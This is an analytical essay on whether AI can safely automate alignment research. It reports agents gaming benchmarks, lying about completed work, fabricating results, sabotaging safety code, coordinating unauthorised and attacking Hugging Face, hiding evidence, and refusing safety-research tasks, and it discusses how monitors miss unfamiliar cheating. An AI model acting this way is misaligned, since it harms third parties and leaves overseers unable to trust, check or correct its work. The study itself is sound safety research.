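The rules partly reflect earlier cheating. In preliminary runs with simpler instructions, OpenAI's Codex agent altered the scoring code, and Claude downloaded a finished model instead of training one. Rank and colleagues responded by making the instructions stricter and adding the judge. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a later benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, points out that some of the final rules are so specific that they look like patches for particular incidents.

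The agents often restated the rules while working and usually looked for legitimate training data. But when Rank and colleagues tested more agents, the judge raised 23 flags for forbidden data across five agents. Most often, an agent had trained on the benchmark. MiniMax M2.5 repeated a set of 448 science questions ten times and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to the test. Others copied test questions into files of supposedly synthetic examples. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official finished model and acknowledged this in its code.

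These cases were easy to recognise once somebody looked, but another was subtler. Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied programming problems but kept the logic and the test cases. It also studied which questions the model it was training had got wrong and wrote training data to target those failures. It is hard to say whether this second practice is cheating, because it resembles a teacher drilling a class on last year's mistakes.

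Opus 4.6 had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, or about 14%. Eight of the 12 were on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, which Opus 4.6 attempted 12 times (three runs for each of four base models). It was never flagged with one of those base models, so if each flag stands for a separate run, it cheated in eight of the other nine runs. Its low final score on the benchmark, 24.7% against 40.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, is consistent with the judge having reset most of its runs. An agent with a modest overall rate of cheating can therefore cheat almost every time on a particular kind of task.

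The results only weakly support Rank and colleagues' suggestion that more capable agents cheat more. They based it on the fact that the best agent also cheated the most, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags, while MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 scored around 10% and cheated in several ways. How each company trained its model may matter more than how capable the model is. Rank and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge may have missed some cases and wrongly flagged others.

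Some of the violations may not have been deliberate. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on test questions that a dataset had labelled "train". In another run, it noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data, then did so four and a half hours later, after many failed attempts. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see. Accidental violations still make results unreliable. If an agent trains a model on the questions from an honesty test, the model will look equally honest whether the agent did it by mistake or on purpose.

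### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating also makes it harder to tell what a model can do. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in the summer of 2026. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. Among other things, it searched for hidden tests and for source code containing the expected answer.

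| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

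The figures differ because nobody knows what the model would have done without cheating. The 11.3-hour figure is too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while the high figure measures skill at cheating if the model cheated because it could not solve them. METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, and did not think it could fully automate AI research. That approach was reasonable in this case, but it depended on having other evidence.

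A company that follows the plan MIRI rejects would need to know how capable its automated researcher is in order to decide what work to give it and what precautions to take. Cheating can make the researcher look more or less capable than it is.

METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

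OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended when working as a coding agent. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, about one in 400 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks included an action users would strongly object to, a far higher rate than with GPT-5.5. R&D World quotes the card as reporting "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Fabrication is a more serious problem for alignment research than cheating on coding tests, because readers may have no test that would expose an invented result.

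### Tasks that nobody can complete honestly

Researchers can measure cheating by setting a task with no honest solution. If the tests contradict the instructions, a program that passes them must have cheated, so researchers do not have to guess at intent or rely on a judge to spot suspicious behavior.

Bowkis and colleagues cite such tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed a task in 29% of samples. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* explains that the second figure comes from Apollo Research and concerns what the model claimed about its work. That figure was up from 7% for GPT-5.4. It isn't comparable to the 45% figure, because an agent can lie about completing a task without having cheated on it, and can also admit to cheating.

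The 45% looks different next to the other results in the same table. Anthropic also ran the test with an added instruction not to cheat. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* gives these rates:

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
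| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Three successive Opus models cheated equally often by default, so training did not reduce the basic tendency. Opus 4.7 was better than the earlier models at following an instruction not to cheat. This helps developers who can foresee the problem and write the instruction, but the model still cheated in one attempt in eight when told not to, which is a lot for research that people intend to rely on.

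Every rate in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit a test of 40 attempts. With 40 attempts, the difference between 45% and 37.5% would be only three attempts and may be due to chance. The fall from 37.5% for Opus 4.6 to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 would be from 15 attempts to five, which is less likely to be due to chance.

Tests on impossible tasks in which a model operates a computer through its screen gave similar results. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates for that model of 13.3% under a neutral prompt and 3.8% with an instruction not to cheat. For Opus 4.6, the rates were 24.0% and 31.6%, so the instruction did not reduce cheating and may have increased it. A remedy that works on one model may not work on another, even within one company's series.

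Trends in cheating differ across the industry. Anthropic's newer models cheated less when told not to, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about its work more often than GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol then set METR's record for cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties, but the older tendencies may remain.

### From cheating to sabotage

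*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, tested whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tests also becomes harmful in other ways. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a pretrained model about ways of cheating, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

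The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also got worse on tests of other misbehaviour that nobody had trained it to do, including cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers had it work on code for safety research, including code from this project, it attempted sabotage in 12% of cases, in ways that would have made reward hacking harder to detect.

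Ordinary safety training only partly repaired this. After RLHF on chat-style requests, the model behaved well in conversations that resembled the training, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Three other remedies were effective:

- **Preventing the cheating.** A model that never learned to reward hack did not develop the wider problems.
- **More varied safety training.** RLHF worked better when it covered more than chat.
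- **Inoculation prompting.** During training, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated almost every time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

The third remedy sounds perverse, but the researchers think it works because the instruction permits the cheating. Without that permission, they argue, a model that cheats learns that it is the kind of system that breaks rules, and this carries over to other situations.

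This is the most direct evidence for a link between reward hacking and the deliberate harm that MIRI fears. A flawed score was enough to produce a model that undermined research meant to catch it. The failure of chat-style safety training also resembles the transfer claim, since the training worked only where the researchers had applied it. But the researchers had picked vulnerable tasks and supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so the 12% is not an estimate of how often commercial models sabotage research. They also discovered the problem and found easy ways to reduce it. Inoculation prompting leaves the cheating in place, though, so users of such a model would still have to find the false results.

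In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research, but some Claude models often refused to take part in such research.

Refusals have since become less common. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to help with 88% of simulated safety-research tasks and Opus 4.7 with 33%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. A refusal slows the work down, but it is visible. The absence of confirmed sabotage is good news for the plan, which depends on trustworthy automated researchers. It is weaker evidence when a model can recognise a test, and it does not rule out unintentional errors or ordinary reward hacking.

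### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity evaluation. This is the largest known case of agents doing real harm while pursuing a score.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. In an independent investigation published in August, METR reported that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents joined the attack. METR found that their main aim seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

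If METR is right about the motive, this was large-scale reward hacking, and it doesn't show that the agents had a hidden objective of their own. That distinction is less reassuring than it might seem, because the agents coordinated without permission and attacked a company outside the test when they stood to gain only information about a score. The attack fits MIRI's argument that a system can push past obstacles to a goal without wanting power.

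The incident fits less well with the idea that such a system would be impossible to catch, because the agents left a record from which investigators could reconstruct much of what happened. However, the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If an automated researcher damaged alignment research inside the company, there might be no outside victim to notice.

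### Why detected cheating cannot show how much goes undetected

Researchers measure cheating by counting the cases they find. If there are no false alarms, the relation is

detected rate = true rate × share of cheating that the monitor catches

The detected rate of cheating provides a minimum for the true rate but no maximum. When a monitor flags 1% of runs, the true rate is barely above 1% if the monitor catches 97.6% of all cheating, but 20% if it catches only 5%. To get a maximum, researchers need to know what share the monitor catches, which they can measure only on cheating they already know about.

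Monitors are good at detecting known kinds of cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems they could easily cheat on, for instance by editing the tests, and checked three detection methods against human review. A language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding tests the agents had never seen improved detection only slightly.

OpenAI has also estimated how its monitor would perform on unfamiliar misbehaviour. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that rates coding agents' actions from 0 to 4, with 4 the most severe. People mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. On 21 real transcripts that OpenAI's staff had rated 3, the monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of trials.

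OpenAI then removed all or nearly all of the description of the misbehaviour being tested from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of the severe cases at least a 2, but fewer than half a 3. Under OpenAI's review process at the time, human reviewers might therefore have missed most severe cases of a kind of misbehaviour not described to the monitor. The test used misbehaviour that OpenAI had already found by other means, so the results may overstate how well the monitor detects kinds that nobody has found.

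Anthropic corrected the count of unintended solutions in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detection process flagged some that the first process had missed.

Training can make the problem worse. If developers penalise the cheating they detect, the model may stop cheating, or it may cheat only in ways they don't detect. The measured rate would fall in either case. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-made research to likewise be concentrated where developers don't detect them.

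GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught the incidents, which OpenAI then shared. METR thinks this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. It credits OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, because a model trained that way might learn to hide its intentions. But METR could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

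On this view, both high and low rates of cheating can be bad news, which resembles the complaint that MIRI's position is unfalsifiable. But researchers can partly tell whether a falling rate means less cheating or better hiding by comparing tasks where cheating is easy to prove, such as impossible ones, with ordinary tasks where they depend on a monitor. If the rate fell only on the tasks that depend on a monitor, the model would probably be getting better at hiding. If it fell on both, the model would probably be cheating less, unless it could tell which tasks were tests. Opus 4.7's better response to instructions is encouraging because it appeared on impossible tasks.

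METR says that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot show that a model hasn't learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which would be a first chance to try to rule out such evasion.

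## Whether people can check alignment research done by AI

MIRI's checking claim is that people cannot reliably tell good AI-made alignment work from bad. The claim applies to honest AI researchers as well as deceptive ones, because an honest one can still make mistakes that its reviewers miss. If the claim is true, a company could use honest AI researchers, review their work carefully, and still deploy a dangerous system because everyone believed it was safe.

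### Judging research and producing it

Leike's main reply is that people can evaluate research more easily than they can produce it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), he pointed out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and that people can choose a smartphone without knowing how to build one. He admitted that there are exceptions, such as cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. But he thought the rule held for academic research, including alignment research, and he repeated this in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024).

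In his favourable examples, people don't have to rely on expert opinion. The score shows who won a match, and a buyer can try the phone. Similarly, a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in Lean, even if people don't yet understand the argument. A method for aligning superintelligence has no score, and people can only try it out by running a superintelligence.

Leike wants AI assistants to point out flaws in work that people can't judge alone. A reviewer might never find a bug in a large program but can usually confirm one that an assistant has found. Leike used this idea to divide tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks unaided, level-two tasks with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, and level-three tasks with an assistant trained on level-two tasks. Level two alone would give people all the alignment research that has no flaw they could confirm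 if it were pointed out. Leike acknowledged that people may not know which level a task is on. An AI might identify the level better than they can, and so detect when nobody can check its work.

The ladder also depends on the assistant finding every important flaw. A reviewer can easily confirm a flaw the assistant points out, but if it points out none, the reviewer can't tell whether the work is sound or the assistant missed something. This matters less with ordinary software, because a missed bug usually shows up later and somebody fixes it.

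### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Leike places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy, and Bowkis and colleagues use the same scale in their critique of automated alignment research. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what a paper's results imply is fuzzy. The problem is with hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. A fuzzy task need not be hard to supervise. For example, nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses reliably, so their answers are good training data.

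Leike accepts much of this description. In a post on X about the weak-to-strong experiment with nine Claude agents, he wrote that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and that evaluating it takes research taste. In his January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*, he calls automated alignment research itself a hard fuzzy task. Anthropic made little progress on such tasks in 2025, and its best guess is that this was because reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has correct answers. If that is right, methods that help a judge reason would have nothing to improve on those tasks, and the failure is partly due to a lack of good test cases. Anthropic still has no demonstration that its methods work on the tasks that matter.

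Leike thinks the plan can go ahead anyway. Researchers can already score progress in several areas, for example by measuring performance gap recovered (PGR), running automated audits and trying to defeat safeguards. In other areas, they could write a marking scheme and refine it until it was hard to exploit. Decisions that need taste take up only a small part of his team's time, so automating the engineering alone would help a great deal. Models with poor taste could also try many ideas, and people could have the most interesting results replicated many times. People only need a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust more than themselves. He expects them to understand its work because alignment research is their own field.

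The point about time is weaker than it looks, because a researcher who takes an hour to choose a bad question can waste the three months spent answering it. A reader commented under the essay that fuzzy judgement is not a separate step that people can check. A model that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. A long task involves dozens of such decisions, too many for people to review them all.

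Leike's optimism in January also relied on automated audits, which showed large improvements between May and November 2025. He called the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. The improvement may well have been real, but Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits had understated how misaligned its models could be.

### Carlsmith's case for trying

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more worried about evaluation than Leike but also wants people to attempt the plan. He first compares the plan with people solving alignment on their own. He uses Leike's idea of a minimum viable product for alignment, which he defines as an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet this definition, so building such an AI can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence.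 If people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build the AI researcher first and then have its help.

This is a good argument that the route exists, but it doesn't show that people would know when they had reached the first stage. Someone who wrongly believes they have a trustworthy AI researcher may be worse off than someone who knows they have none. Carlsmith recognises this worry and suspects that much of the resistance to automated alignment research comes from the risk of relying on AI that isn't aligned well enough.

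He lists several ways the effort could fail. Even unlimited research at the level of the best experts might not solve the problem, or a company might give the research too little time, computing power or staff. The AI might scheme, sabotaging the research or holding back its best work. An AI that isn't scheming might still produce poor research because the field is young and has few good examples to train on, because nobody did the tedious engineering needed to make the AI good at the job, or because people couldn't tell good research from bad.

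Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of research and judging the process that produced it. People usually do both. When they read a colleague's paper, they usually have reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get the right answer rather than to impress them. They have less reason to believe this of an AI, so people who can recognise a solution in a colleague's work may not be able to recognise one in an AI's. To judge the process behind an AI's work, they would need to know how an AI that does well on tasks they can check behaves on tasks they can't. Carlsmith hopes to learn this from experiments on behaviour and from looking inside the models.

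He also sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. Most science is harder to judge, but scientists have a good record of judging it because they can run experiments and check mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and their record is much worse, as the long disagreements in philosophy and politics show. Most alignment research today is empirical and resembles ordinary science. Threat models, overall strategies and arguments that a system is safe are more conceptual.

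Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first. Large numbers of automated researchers could then test ways of checking AI work and improve the tools for looking inside models, which would help people automate conceptual research safely. This depends on whether people can build a trustworthy automated researcher without much new conceptual work, and he is only cautiously optimistic that they can. He concedes that even the argument for trusting the first such researcher is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

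Carlsmith favours trying to automate alignment research because the alternatives look no better to him. These are hoping that alignment is easy, arranging a long global pause, or using AI to develop emulations of human brains that would then do the research. He thinks it would be unwise to count on any of them, though he considers restraint in building more capable AI extremely important even if the automation succeeds. MIRI is trying to bring about the pause that Carlsmith doesn't expect, so their disagreement is partly about politics, and experiments on automated researchers can't settle that part.

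### How honest research can lead to a wrong verdict

Bowkis and colleagues focus on the step where people combine the evidence. They describe a chain in which each generation of agents works with people to study the next generation. This work produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, the developers deploy that agent, and it helps assess its own successor.

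They assume that the first agent is not scheming. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because people would know they had failed. They worry about an assessment that looks convincing but is wrong.

A single study can introduce an error. Researchers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to measure something else, such as its answers on an honesty test, and judge what the result implies about its alignment. People would make most of these judgements at first, though an agent that tests another model for bad behaviour already decides which behaviours to look for, how to set up the scenario and how to read the transcript. Later agents would also invent the measures. If an agent invented a score similar to PGR, and the new score had a subtle flaw, every method that other agents tuned to raise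 it could inherit the flaw.

The assessment can also be wrong even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty, because the studies may all depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, so if the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose people start with even odds that a model is safe. Each study of it has a 0.9 probability of being favourable if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is not, so each favourable study triples the odds of safety. Ten independent favourable studies multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, so the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 1 in 59,000.

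Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw makes every study favourable whether or not the model is safe. After *n* favourable studies out of *n*, the odds of safety are

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9ⁿ) : (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3ⁿ)

For ten studies this is about 0.414 to 0.100, which leaves a risk of about 19%.

| Studies, all favourable | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
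|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 13% |
| 10 | 1 in 59,000 | 19% |
| 20 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 32% |
| 50 | Practically zero | 49% |

If the studies may share a flaw, the risk is lowest after four studies and then rises. Even a safe model should fail about one study in ten, so 50 favourable results in a row almost certainly mean that the studies are flawed, and the risk estimate returns to about what it was before them. If nine of the ten studies were favourable and one was not, the risk would be only about 1 in 2,800, because in this example a single unfavourable result proves that the flaw is absent. Real flaws are more likely to push results in one direction than to determine them completely, so a few unfavourable results would not rule them out.

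Reviewers who know about the 10% chance can do this calculation and decide not to deploy. The danger is that they don't know about it or underestimate it. To bring the risk below 1 in 1,000 with ten favourable studies, they would have to be about 99.97% sure that the studies shared no such flaw. Judging whether they share one is itself a fuzzy task, and an agent may have helped with it.

Bowkis and colleagues trace shared flaws to agents that may have the same weights and training data, human reviewers with the same biases, and common methods. Some of these links are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique. Others may be missed when papers are compared two at a time, because a group of papers can be dependent even if no pair is. New links can also arise suddenly. If a new agent learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once. Having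 an agent pick a few key papers would make the calculations easier, but people would then have to trust its choice.

### Why trial and error may not be enough

Science usually recovers from scientists' bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to give it up. The mistake did little harm in the meantime. Mistakes are harder to correct in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test conclusively.

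The most serious mistake in alignment is deploying a misaligned system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and people may have no chance to correct it. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, explains this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a drug to a patient shows whether it works but may kill the patient, while testing it in a dish is safe but may mislead. Capability researchers can get fairly direct and fairly safe feedback, since a bad idea eventually leads to a poor benchmark score or lost profit. Alignment researchers may not be able to get such feedback for superintelligence. Griffin also contributed to the core content of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so his note is not independent support for it.

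The argument fully applies only when a mistaken deployment can't be reversed. The failures of 2026 could be reversed, and companies may learn from many more like them before a fatal mistake is possible. But those lessons would help only if they improved the methods people use to judge later systems, and a long series of successful repairs could make people overconfident.

### Whether AI makes the errors harder to find

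People also misjudge fuzzy questions, share assumptions and convince one another of things that are false, and Bowkis and colleagues say that undetected errors would occur whoever did the research. Their case against automation therefore depends on whether people will find it harder to spot an AI's errors than a person's. They give five reasons to expect this, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

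The first is training on human approval. An AI that learns from reviewers' ratings learns to avoid only the kinds of error that reviewers notice. Human researchers also want to please reviewers, but they haven't been trained on many thousands of ratings. Leike described an experiment in 2024 that gives related evidence, though it rewarded correct answers rather than approval. OpenAI trained small models to solve primary-school maths problems, and people had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As the training went on, people became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Training can therefore make work harder to check even when it doesn't reward the model for being persuasive. The problems were very easy and the time limit was artificial, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be for research papers.

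Bowkis and colleagues also expect AIs that do research to make the same mistakes as one another. Human science has rival groups with different training and blind spots, whereas a company may use thousands of copies of one model. In the weak-to-strong experiment, nine copies of Claude soon converged on a few ideas when people did not give them different starting points. This is some evidence for shared mistakes, because agents that all choose one approach will all be exposed to its flaws, although converging on ideas is not the same as sharing errors.

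AI research is also hard to check because an AI may make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Reviewers would easily catch that hypothetical mistake, but models can recognise who wrote a text from clues that people don't notice, and reviewers would not think to look for those. The volume of work also puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly. Leike told Filan in 2023 that if AI did the work of millions of people, nobody could look at all of it and reviewers would miss many important bugs. This is in tension with his later point that people will understand the work because it is their own field, since expertise doesn't help with papers that nobody has time to read.

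The last reason is that solutions for superintelligence may rely on arguments no person can follow. This is the most worrying reason and the one with the least evidence. So far, people have been able to follow the methods that AI agents have invented for alignment.

Bowkis and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of how often experts miss errors in AI-made and human-made alignment research of similar quality. They conclude only that, after human review, AI-made research could contain more errors than equivalent human research. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AI systems often oversell their work and play down its problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Experts also easily rejected the two agent-written papers of July 2026. This experience with current agents doesn't settle the matter, because people can describe only the errors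 they found.

AI researchers are also easier to study than human ones. People can run the same agent on the same question a thousand times, give it tasks with known answers and examine its internal activity, but they can do very little of this with a human scientist. If companies used these methods fully, they might learn more about an AI researcher's typical errors than anyone knows about a human colleague's.

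### Training on easier tasks

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to get reliable work on tasks that are hard to supervise. One, which they call generalisation, is to train an agent on related tasks that people can mark, then rely on the skill carrying over. For example, developers might want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They could instead train it to predict how models will do on existing honesty tests, because people can check those predictions against the results.

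An agent that predicts such results well may have learned a lot about what makes models honest. Or it may have learned only how models behave on those tests, in which case the training is no better than the tests. To tell which, people would have to grade the experiments the agent designs, but they trained it to predict results because they couldn't grade experiments reliably. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that reinforcement learning on more and more checkable tasks will produce good judgement everywhere. Models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but people can judge writing fairly well, so ordinary training on human feedback explains the success.

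Experiments from 2026 show that it is hard to predict how well a method will generalise. The Claude agents' best weak-to-strong method did only about half as well on coding as on the chat task, and one prompt-injection fix that Chen and colleagues tested barely worked on a second benchmark for the same failure. The researchers found this out because they could mark the answers. On a hard-to-supervise task they could not have done so, and would have had only the favourable result from the first test.

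Bowkis and colleagues suggest that a detailed theory of generalisation could replace this marking if it reliably predicted which skills carry over. Without such a theory, people need a better way to judge work on the real task, so this remedy partly depends on the other one.

### Scalable oversight

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge difficult work. People can also improve human judgement directly, by choosing and training reviewers carefully or by having experts compare their estimates in a structured way, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. Most of the more ambitious methods break a question into parts. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person has to judge only the point that decides the dispute.

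Some of those points will be fuzzy too. A judge might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a new agent, and experts may disagree about that. Breaking up the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research. Carlsmith thinks a large team of untrained online workers probably could not evaluate a new string theory paper, even if somebody divided it into small tasks and AI systems debated each one. But he adds that at first people only need to evaluate work at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier than superhuman work to evaluate.

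Combining the parts is a separate difficulty. Debate suits deductive arguments, where true premises and valid steps guarantee a true conclusion, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. In the example of the ten studies, a judge could assess each study correctly and still report a risk of 1 in 59,000 instead of 19% by treating the studies as independent. Bowkis and colleagues know of no method that handles this satisfactorily.

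Leike has proposed a way to measure whether oversight works. Researchers take a model's answer and plant a flaw in a copy of it. They then show reviewers either the original or the flawed copy, and give some of the reviewers an AI assistant. If the assistant is useful, the reviewers who have it will find more of the planted flaws. Leike reported that in an early experiment on summaries, people who read AI-written criticisms found more flaws. The method's main weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

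OpenAI later trained a model to find bugs that people had planted in code written by ChatGPT. It missed far fewer bugs than ordinary ChatGPT, although OpenAI tested it on the same kind of bug it had trained on. In a more realistic test, people who had to pick out faulty programs without running them did slightly better on average with the model's help, but the difference could have been due to chance. Leike called the result a "resounding 'maybe'".

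A third experiment trained models to write solutions that are easy to check. One model tried to solve maths problems correctly and another tried to write convincing wrong solutions, while a small model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. People checked solutions more accurately and quickly as this training went on, the opposite of what happened when OpenAI rewarded only correct answers. The small model was evidently a useful stand-in for a human judge. But the model that wrote checkable solutions performed well below what Leike thought it could do. He suggested letting a model think freely first and then write a clear version for the reader, which his team had not tried.

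These results show that oversight can help on tasks with known answers. The models used are several generations old, and stronger assistants may do much better. However, Anthropic's more recent work on hard fuzzy tasks made little progress with newer models.

Bowkis and colleagues propose tests that come closer to the real problem. Non-experts could use AI help to judge work that experts can grade, or agents could continue research projects that were finished after their training data ends. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them, which would show what kinds of error survive review. Another proposal is to condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. Researchers would score these studies by how well a separate agent could use them to predict the original research's conclusions.

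### What many fast researchers could and could not fix

The strongest reason for optimism is the amount of work that AI researchers could do. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, whereas a company can add AI researchers by buying more chips. If each were as good as a leading human expert, they could try far more methods, search one another's work for flaws and run oversight experiments that people have not had time for. According to Carlsmith, people could review the work as it appears and intervene only when they find a problem, without holding up each step. He also expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluation because they need it to automate medicine, business strategy and capability research. He warns that this effort may come too late if capability research accelerates first.

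More researchers would help people find methods. They would also help remove independent mistakes, such as a bug in one experiment, because other agents would probably fail to replicate the result. They would do much less to remove a mistake that all the agents share. This limits Leike's suggestion to replicate the most interesting results many times, since a hundred replications by the same model may only repeat its error.

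Using different models and methods would help more. Suppose the ten studies in the example came from two such groups of five, each with a separate 10% chance of a flaw. Ten favourable results would then leave a risk of about 2.6% instead of 19%. AIs from two rival companies could each do one group of studies, or an AI could do one and humans the other. In practice their flaws would not be completely separate, because different companies' models are trained on much of the same text and researchers in the field share many assumptions. Rival companies would also have to give each other access to unreleased systems.

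People can protect themselves more simply by trusting AI-made research less. If they gave a million AI-written papers the weight of a few thousand human ones, they would rarely be badly overconfident. The plan could still fail, because the discounted evidence might never be strong enough to justify deploying the next system. The result could be a harmless delay or a catastrophe, depending on what the company does when the evidence is too weak and its rivals are not waiting.

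### Where Bowkis and colleagues part from MIRI

Bowkis and colleagues agree with MIRI that people can test alignment methods reliably only on systems weaker than themselves, and that those methods may stop working on stronger ones. They also agree that present misalignment is often easy to catch because models write down their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. Finally, they agree that developers can't rely on learning from a failed deployment, so the agents that help with the assessment have to get the hard judgements right the first time.

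They argue that the plan could produce misleading assessments, but they do not reject it, and they treat the causes as open research problems. They write that solving these problems would make automated research more likely to provide alignment solutions that people can trust. They also start from the case of an agent that is not scheming and describe the hope that each generation will be only slightly more capable than the last. MIRI doubts that developers can count on either condition.

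Because of its transfer claim, MIRI sees an agent's move from training to real use as one of the main dangers. Bowkis and colleagues are less concerned, because developers can keep training an agent on what it does after deployment. That works only for failures that people notice and survive, whereas MIRI worries about one that would kill everyone.
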